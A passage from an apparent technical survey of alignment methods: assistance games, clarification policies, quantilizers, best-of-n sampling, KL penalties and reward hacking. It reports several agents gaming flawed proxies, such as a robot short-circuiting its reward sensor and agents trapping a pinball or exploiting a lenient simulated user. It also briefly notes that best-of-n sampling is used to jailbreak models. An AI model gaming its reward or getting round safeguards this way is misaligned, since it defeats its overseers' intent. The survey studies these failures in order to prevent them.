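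They therefore measure regret against 63 percent of the best pair's reward. If the best pair would have earned 900 points, the target is 569, and players who earned 500 have a regret of 69. In their main algorithm, the human follows her half of the computed plan and the assistant learns from rewards how to respond to each of her actions. The assistant has to adapt whenever her plan changes, so the algorithm is designed to change her plan rarely.

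The regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, falling to 0.03 per round over a million rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the human can encode each new policy in a series of actions. This reduces the growth to about T^(1/2), or 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors.

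The constants are large, however. With ten actions for each player, the first bound is roughly 100 × T^(3/4), which exceeds T until T reaches 100 million. Since nobody can lose more than a point per round, the bound gives no useful guarantee for shorter interactions.

### Why 63 percent is the limit

The toolbox game is a version of maximum coverage, the classic problem of covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets, k. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is extremely hard to distinguish cases where k sets can cover every item from cases where no k sets can cover much more than 63 percent of them.

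Suppose an efficient learner could guarantee more than 63 percent in every assistance game. Someone with a coverage problem could turn it into a toolbox game with k bells, let the learner play for long enough, and check whether any of its policies scored clearly above 63 percent. If one did, the sets can cover everything, because no policy could score that high otherwise. The learner might miss a good policy by chance, but it would never give a false positive.

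NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP is the class that efficient randomized algorithms can solve with this kind of one-sided error. A better learner would therefore imply that RP = NP, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

This limit applies to the hardest games. Many others are easier, such as those with a free signal for every goal, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can solve quickly. The problem is also hard because both policies must be chosen at once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that when the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's best response in this game can be computed in polynomial time. So the theorem doesn't rule out the approach behind AssistanceZero, although longer games still have the general difficulty of POMDPs.

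The positive result also has limited practical use so far. The algorithm's running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so it is impractical when there are 10^400 possible houses. Each round allows only one exchange. The human must also follow the algorithm, which requires keeping track of a weighted mixture of menus, and no real user will do that. Finally, the sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance. If it can depend on the players' earlier actions, there are games with two human actions in which any learner loses at least a sixth of a point per round, however long it plays.

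### Language models as assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a way to extend their approach to language models. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, since its reward would depend on the user's goal rather than on how good a single reply looks.

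One obstacle is that nobody can list everything a user might want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) addresses this with a method called GOOD, which keeps a changing list of possible goals in ordinary language. GOOD judges how likely each goal is by having a language model simulate users with different intentions (*Open-Universe Assistance Games*). Tracking goals this way helped in three kinds of tasks, compared with relying on the conversation alone.

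*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistance game to decide when an assistant should ask a question. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model makes a few guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user.

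For example, suppose an assistant gets a request with two possible meanings, which have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The right action earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and asking the user which meaning is right reduces the reward by 0.1. The expected reward is 0.6 for acting immediately and 0.9 for asking first, so the assistant should ask. If the likelier meaning had a probability of 95 percent, acting immediately would earn 0.95 on average, so the assistant should act. If the user can correct a wrong guess, and a correction reduces the reward by 0.1, acting first earns an average of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 even at 60 percent, which is better than asking.

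Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification when users could correct its answers, as expected from the example. When set to reason for longer, ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra effort to polish their answers.

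Other researchers train the assistant itself. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), only a simulated user knows the intended meaning of a question, and the assistant learns when to ask for clarification, when to answer directly and when to cover several meanings in one answer.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real people. The paper doesn't use the term "assistance game," but its setup closely follows the plan of Laidlaw and colleagues. During training, a simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, the two exchange up to five messages each, and judges who know the goal score the conversation. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The results depended heavily on which simulator played the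 user.

### What if the model of the human is wrong?

All these methods train or plan using a model of a person. A common objection is that real people will behave differently from the model, and that a powerful optimizer will exploit the difference.

There is good evidence that this happens. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes. A robot that ignored her learning was worse than no robot in almost every case. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a language model was trained with an overly cooperative simulated user that revealed the next part of the goal whenever the model asked if there was anything more to add. The model soon asked little else, so the researchers had to write a stricter simulated user for training.

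Suh and colleagues measured the effect on real users. They trained copies of the same small language model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The other had been fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots, an approach that *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes as standard. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks and compared two assistants' replies side by side for at least five turns.

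Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same user. Yet real people preferred the trained assistant to the original model only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. For the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, the figure was 58 percent. A larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant on a benchmark of real requests, but a larger fine-tuned one did. The problem was therefore the role-playing user's lack of realism.

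One reply is that developers can learn the model of the human from data, and the Minecraft experiments suggest they may not need much. After five minutes of building alone, real people had completed 42 percent of a house. A simulated human trained only to maximize reward had completed 96 percent, while one that only imitated recordings had completed 17 percent because its small mistakes added up. The version Laidlaw and colleagues chose for their study, which combines imitation with tree search, had completed 44 percent using data from just 18 games by five people. Assistants trained with this kind of simulated human also worked best with the other simulated humans, while those trained with reward maximizers did worst.

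But a realistic model of Minecraft players is much easier to build than one of everyone who uses a chatbot. These studies also mostly measured how helpful the assistants were. For safety, it matters more whether people can still correct an assistant that has misunderstood them.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects people to teach it does better here even if its model is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But their example with building blocks shows that this stronger response can also lead to mistakes. Suppose the human wants one block beside the stack and one on top, and isn't trying to signal anything. Half the time she will start with the block beside the stack. The robot will take this as a clear sign that she wants both blocks there and build the wrong shape. A literal robot that began with an 80 percent belief in the right shape would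 have finished it correctly.

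## How can a quantilizer be run, and what happened when one was?

In an assistance game, the robot tries to learn what a person wants. The designers of a quantilizer instead accept that the proxy reward is wrong in some cases, and limit how hard the agent can optimize it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies worlds with a finite number of states, none of which people consider perfect. It proves that a proxy can be wrong about just one state and still lead a strong optimizer to the worst possible outcome. In the paper's example, two trains approach two switches at a railway junction. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one train wastes time, and turning both makes them crash. The proxy is right about three of the four switch settings, but it gives the crash the highest score.

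### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It needs a proxy reward, a base distribution over actions and a number q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action takes the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it.

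Suppose human operators set the junction with the probabilities below.

| Setting | Value to people | Proxy reward | Human operators | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% | 99% | 90% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the operators, who achieve an average value of 0.77. With q = 0.1 it achieves 0.89, because it avoids turning trains unnecessarily and rarely crashes them. The average falls to 0.81 at q = 0.01, and at q = 0.001 the quantilizer always crashes the trains, as does an agent that maximizes the proxy.

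### The guarantee

In the table, the crash becomes 10 times as likely at q = 0.1 and 100 times as likely at q = 0.01. This is the most that can happen to any action. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of the action, which the proxy leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

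expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

The designers don't need to know what the hidden harm is, as long as they know that the base distribution rarely causes it. For example, if people cause a certain kind of disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. Over 1,000 choices, the probability of at least one disaster is at most 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for people.

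No other agent can get more proxy reward than a quantilizer while keeping to the same limit for every possible hidden cost. All of the cost might fall on a single action, so an agent that keeps to the limit can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under that cap because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none.

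### Sampling and imitation

A quantilizer is easy to run for a single choice. With q = 0.01, a program can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all and pick one at random from the best 10. Picking the best sample instead is called best-of-n sampling.

This shortcut preserves the guarantee. Each draw has probability D(a) of producing action a, and the program picks any given draw with probability at most 1 in 10. With 1,000 draws, the probability of choosing a is therefore at most 1,000 × D(a) × 1/10, or 100 × D(a), the same cap as before. The program loses only a little proxy reward, because the best 10 of 1,000 samples may not all belong to the true top 1 percent.

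The program needs at least about 1/q samples, however many actions are possible. That is about 100 samples for q = 0.01 and about a billion for q = one billionth. Lowering q therefore increases the computation needed, and it also weakens the guarantee.

Sampling requires a way to score actions without carrying them out. A reward model can score a language model's answers, but a robot can't try 1,000 ways of crossing a road, so it needs a good simulator.

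Designers can also start from recordings of people doing the task. They rank the recordings by proxy reward, keep the top fraction q, and train a neural network to imitate those. The agent then doesn't need to sample when it acts. But the network only approximates the quantilizer, and its mistakes could be harmful.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which is fair for long tasks but too pessimistic for single choices.

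### Tasks with many steps

Suppose an agent applies q = 0.1 at each step of a ten-step task. Each step can become 10 times as likely, so the whole sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. A sequence that a person would follow once in ten billion attempts could become certain, even if each step looks ordinary. MIRI's announcement also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly.

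The agent can instead rank whole plans. With q = 0.1, the same sequence then happens at most once in a billion attempts. But the agent has to sample whole plans and predict how each would turn out. It also gains much less, since a factor of 10 spread evenly over ten steps makes each step only 26 percent more likely. Spread over 1,000 steps, it makes each step only 0.2 percent more likely, so the agent acts almost exactly like a person throughout.

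A designer could compensate by making q smaller, but an agent that ranks whole plans would need about ten billion samples to be as selective as the agent that chooses step by step. At 1,000 plans per second, sampling would take nearly four months. The step-by-step agent needs about 100 samples.

Less computation is needed when the total hidden harm is the sum of the harm in each state. The agent can then be limited to visiting each state at most 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does. Finding the best policy within these limits is a linear program, solvable in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. But harm often comes from a combination of steps. For example, typing any one character of a stolen password is harmless, so a limit on each keystroke would not prevent the theft.

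### A robot with a faulty reward sensor

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of the quantilizer that uses no human demonstrations. The paper is about agents that receive false rewards, such as a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

The quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold, goes there and stays. The base distribution is therefore uniform over states, which is reasonable only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

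Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Suppose that at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, and that at least half of all states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. With a threshold of about 0.97, at least 3 percent of states qualify. At most about one in 30 of those is corrupt, so the agent picks a genuine one about 97 percent of the time. Its average true reward is then at least 0.94 out of 1.

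The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9 each, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compared their agent with ordinary Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favors those with higher Q-values. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

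| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. Softmax did little better, which shows that randomness alone isn't enough to avoid the tile. If many actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up there. The quantilizer avoids this by picking among states rather than actions.

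Most of the quantilizer's results are close to what we'd predict by counting tiles. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile above the threshold, a random pick finds a goal four times out of five, for an average reward of 0.72. With two goal tiles, the predicted average is 0.6. With one, it is 0.45, but the results at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 were well below that. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the large differences between the agents' scores can't come from the quantilizer's definition and are probably due to how the agents learned.

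The averages also don't show the large risk in any single run, which arises because this kind of quantilizer makes one random choice and then keeps to it. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.4, about what one would expect if most runs settled on a goal and the others stayed on the corrupt tile.

In most environments an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also defined a more general quantilizer. It looks for policies that earn their rewards in different states, because sampling only by highest reward could yield thousands of policies that all reach the same corrupt state. It favors policies that earn reward in many states, since these are less likely to depend on a corrupt one.

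This requires estimating the value of every policy. Even the small grid, with 25 tiles and five actions, has 5²⁵ (about 300 million billion) policies that assign one action to each tile. Everitt and colleagues call the general version unsuitable for practical use and leave finding an approximation to later research.

### When the guarantee is worth having

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer offers a better guarantee than imitation or maximization. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part the designer left out. The demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' true reward by no more than k on average.

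If the hidden part can only lower the true reward, the quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. Its expected true reward is at least the average proxy reward of the top fraction q, minus k/q. The next table uses invented scores to show how this guarantee depends on q.

| q | Average proxy reward | Guarantee if k = 1 | Guarantee if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 49 | 38 |
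| 0.5 | 60 | 58 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 70 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 95 | −5 | −1,105 |

When the hidden cost is small, moderate selection helps a lot. When it is larger, imitation is the best of these choices.

The ranking changes if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than some fixed loss. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus that loss, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the demonstrators' proxy reward minus k. The better of these two guarantees is always at least as good as the quantilizer's.

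If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half does hidden harm of 1,000. These cancel out, so the demonstrations look harmless on average, with k = 0. But if the harmful actions have slightly higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those and loses 1,000 every time.

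This case is hard to rule out because many ordinary decisions have large effects that nobody foresees, and a doctor's habits may include important steps that the score doesn't measure.

### Three tasks with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy.

| Task | Recordings | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
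|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

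Carey recorded people doing the first two tasks and took the pinball games from an existing dataset. He then trained neural networks to imitate the top-ranked recordings and reported results from five training runs at each of four values of q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01). He compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

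In all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but the others hardly improved on it. The paper's summary states that quantilization beat the baselines, but the maximizer was the only baseline it beat in all three tasks.

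These results don't match the theory well. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden part can only lower the reward, but imitation did best there. The one clear success was in Hopper, which has no guarantee. Quantilizing worked there because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so ranking by the flawed proxy happened to select better examples.

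A shortage of data may explain part of the failure. The top 1 percent is only about 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't even clearly raise the proxy reward, so the networks had probably failed to learn what made the top games better. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imitation with little data than about quantilizers. It does show a drawback of this method, since stricter selection leaves fewer examples to learn from.

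### Where does a trusted base distribution come from?

The guarantee is relative to the quantilizer's base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is bad. Suppose the designers of the railway agent had no data on operators and treated all four settings as equally likely. With q = 0.5, the agent would crash the trains half the time and achieve an average value of 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by choosing at random.

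Human behavior is the obvious source for a quantilizer's base distribution, but recordings cover only a small part of what people might do, so in practice the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why using an imitator matters. They study agents that receive a KL penalty for departing from a base policy. They call this method closely related to quantilization, and much of their argument applies to quantilizers too.

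They consider an ideal imitator that gives weight to every possible program for predicting people, with more weight on shorter programs. One program predicts that people will go on behaving as they always have. Another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that maximize the proxy reward. The two agree on everything that has happened so far, so the recordings give no evidence against the second. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth as much weight as the first.

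The imitator therefore assigns about a one-in-a-million probability to reward maximization in the new situation, even if real people would never behave that way. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises this probability to at most about one in 10,000, which may be acceptable. With q = 0.000001, reward maximization could become certain. More recordings help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

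Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this would avoid the problem, but the imitator is also intractable, so they could not test it.

A base distribution can also be too narrow. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. Its imitation of a person almost never produces a correct solution. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10,000, because it can make any outcome, whether a disaster or a success, at most 100 times more likely.

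### How small should q be?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a middle setting. It concerns proxies that contain only a modest amount of information about what people want. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a proxy causes a catastrophe. But with little enough optimization pressure, an agent using the same proxy can do better than one with no proxy.

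Finding that setting is harder, because the best q in Carey's formula depends on k, the hidden cost of the demonstrations, and designers can't measure a cost they haven't thought of. The rate of a known type of disaster is also hard to measure when the disaster is rare. If people make 10,000 choices without a disaster, the designers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's rate could be as high as 3 percent per choice.

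### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only an optimizer that tries a small number of options. A program that draws 1,000 options and keeps one of the best does resemble an optimizer that stops after 1,000 attempts. If the critics are right, a quantilizer adds nothing to the old idea of keeping an AI system weak.

The comparison is accurate about how much the agent searches, but it leaves out where the options come from. An optimizer that chooses its own candidates could find the railway crash after checking just four settings. A quantilizer that draws 100 settings from the operators' distribution and picks at random from the best 10 crashes the trains at most 1 percent of the time. The protection comes from the operators' good habits, and a search budget alone doesn't provide it. The protection shrinks as q does, and a quantilizer with a very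 small q is in practice an optimizer.

A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer. This is a known problem with satisficers, agents that accept any result above some standard, because building a maximizer is a good way to meet the standard. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if it is rare under the base distribution. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to use quantilization in the agents it builds or in improvements to itself.

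How serious this is depends on the job. A human railway operator would almost never write an optimization program, so a quantilizer imitating a railway operator would rarely write one either, but programmers write them often. If 5 percent of programmers would solve a given task that way, and those solutions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would always solve it that way.

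## Do the limits used in language-model training and sampling amount to quantilization?

Developers commonly limit optimization in language models by choosing among a fixed number of sampled outputs, or by penalizing the model during training for moving away from its starting point. Choosing among n outputs gives the same guarantee as a quantilizer, but the training penalty doesn't, because it limits only the average change across outputs and can let a single output become far more likely.

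### The best-of-n bound

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n outputs without changing the base model. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which do extra computation for each answer, often use related techniques.

If the base model gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance that it turns up anywhere in n draws is at most n × p. The program can only return an answer it has drawn, so

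probability under best-of-n ≤ n × p

This is the quantilizer's cap with q = 1/n, so it gives the same guarantee that the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base model's. With n = 16, a harmful answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts will appear at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. The cap also holds when answers tie, since the proof in *BOND* (2024) covers ties and splits the exact probability into n terms, none larger than p.

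*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives another exact formula, this one for the probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. That probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than the answer and G is the share that score lower. At the railway junction from the previous section, human operators cause the crash 0.1 percent of the time and the proxy ranks it highest, so F is 1 and G is 0.999. Best-of-16 therefore crashes the trains 1.59 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a quantilizer with q = 1/16.

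Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

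### Same cap, different choices

A quantilizer has a sharp cutoff, while best-of-n favors higher-scoring outputs gradually. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that best-of-n multiplies an output's probability under the base model by n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the base model's outputs that score lower. The table shows this factor for each method.

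| Output's rank by proxy reward | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer, q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 3.3 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 7.4 | 16 |
| 99th percentile | 13.8 | 16 |
| Highest | 16 | 16 |

About 36 percent of best-of-16's choices come from below the quantilizer's cutoff. Its average choice is at the 94th percentile, compared with the 97th for the quantilizer. A quantilizer could match best-of-16's average rank with a cap of 8.5, so the quantilizer selects more strongly for the same guarantee.

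Best-of-n has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer in the table, 1.84 nats compared with 2.77. The quantilizer's divergence is ln 16 because it makes every output it can choose 16 times as likely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n comes close to the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. For avoiding rare disasters, though, the cap on how much more likely any output can become matters more than KL divergence.

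The cap is also useful only while n is small compared with the number of draws it usually takes to get a harmful answer. Beirami and colleagues mention that people use best-of-n to jailbreak models, meaning to get answers the developers tried to prevent. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, 10,000 draws have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

Applying the method to parts of an answer is another danger. In blockwise best-of-n, the program picks the best of several continuations and then does the same for the next block. Beirami and colleagues say this generally reaches similar tradeoffs between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. But the caps multiply, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses step by step. With four options for each of ten blocks, a complete answer can become about a million times as likely.

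### What a KL penalty leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best policy for this objective, each output's probability is its base probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose β is 1, one answer scores 20 and all the others score 0. If the base model gives the high-scoring answer once in a million attempts, the best policy gives it 99.8 percent of the time, because the gain of about 20 points exceeds the penalty of about 14.

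A fixed limit on KL divergence has the same weakness. Under a limit of 1.84 nats, the most that best-of-16 sampling can reach, a policy could raise an answer's probability from a base of one in a million to about one in six. Best-of-16 could raise it to at most 16 in a million. The limit allows the larger increase because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, and the logarithm of this 165,000-fold increase is only about 12.

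The penalty does imply a cap if the proxy reward has a limited range. With β at 1 and scores between 0 and 3, the best policy can't make any answer more than e³ (about 20) times as likely as it was under the original model. But limiting the range can distort the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses if its designers cut off its reward at some maximum gain or loss.

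A KL penalty can still be useful without a cap. For example, the theorem about moderate optimization in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* depends on a KL penalty.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues asked when a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and whether the penalty protects depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than an exponential curve.

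For example, suppose the base model's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of exceeding 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, which would add at least 10 points to the average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 would also add at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In this second case, the policy behaves like the base model 99.999 percent of the time, so its true value is hardly any better even though its average proxy reward is much higher. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

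Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimization achieves nothing, but the policy doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

They prove a similar result for an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base model's. In that case, a quantilizer still limits hidden costs but gains nothing from further selection. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, both kinds of optimization can keep raising the true value.

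Measurements by Kwa and colleagues in 2024 were fairly reassuring. They examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high rewards found only sequences that the chat model would almost never write. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would move 13.35 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

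These results did not explain earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which true performance fell under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggested that this happens because errors depend on true value. For instance, if the large errors occur mainly in mediocre answers, selecting for high scores will select mediocre answers even when the errors are light-tailed.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if the errors vary most among the worst answers. They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of responses had a smaller share of correct answers than the full set.

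One of those reward models did best with n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others made the results worse as soon as n exceeded 1, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of the three was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, so light-tailed scores on ordinary text give little assurance that raising n won't reduce accuracy. Across all the combinations, the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers predicted this very well, but measuring it requires knowing which answers are correct.

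### When more sampling starts to hurt

Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 percent got their high scores by mistake and are worth 0. The table gives the average true value at different levels of selection.

| Cap on how much likelier an output can become | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
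| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0 |

Both methods help at first and then do worse than the base model. The quantilizer does better under moderate selection, but then gets worse faster because its sharp cutoff eventually leaves only the bad answers. The guarantee still holds at a cap of 16, but it is weak when 5 percent of the base model's outputs are bad.

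Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where the true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that, for best-of-n, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to look for a higher one at a larger n.

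Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this peak using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune two other ways of sampling:

- Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and chooses among them at random, favoring those with higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that it approaches the best policy under a KL penalty as n grows, with a remaining gap proportional to 1/n.
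- Best-of-Poisson makes the number of draws random. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty.

Like a quantilizer, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson limit how many times more likely an output can become than under the base model, because they can only return outputs they have drawn. The limit is n for soft best-of-n and the average number of draws for best-of-Poisson.

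Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they had deliberately made wrong about the highest scores. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts to test small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true reward. With some of the small models, true reward showed the same rise and fall, and tuning found the peak. Others were misleading from the start, so the best setting was to ignore them and use the base model.

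The main difficulty is getting the true scores. A developer can sometimes use a slower, better judge on a small sample, but that judge may also make errors. Gui and colleagues add that a test with 32 responses per prompt can't show what happens at larger n. In their tests, a limit on n chosen from one half of the data improved accuracy on the other half by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations. Soft best-of-n improved it by the same amount.

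### Limits on the states a policy visits

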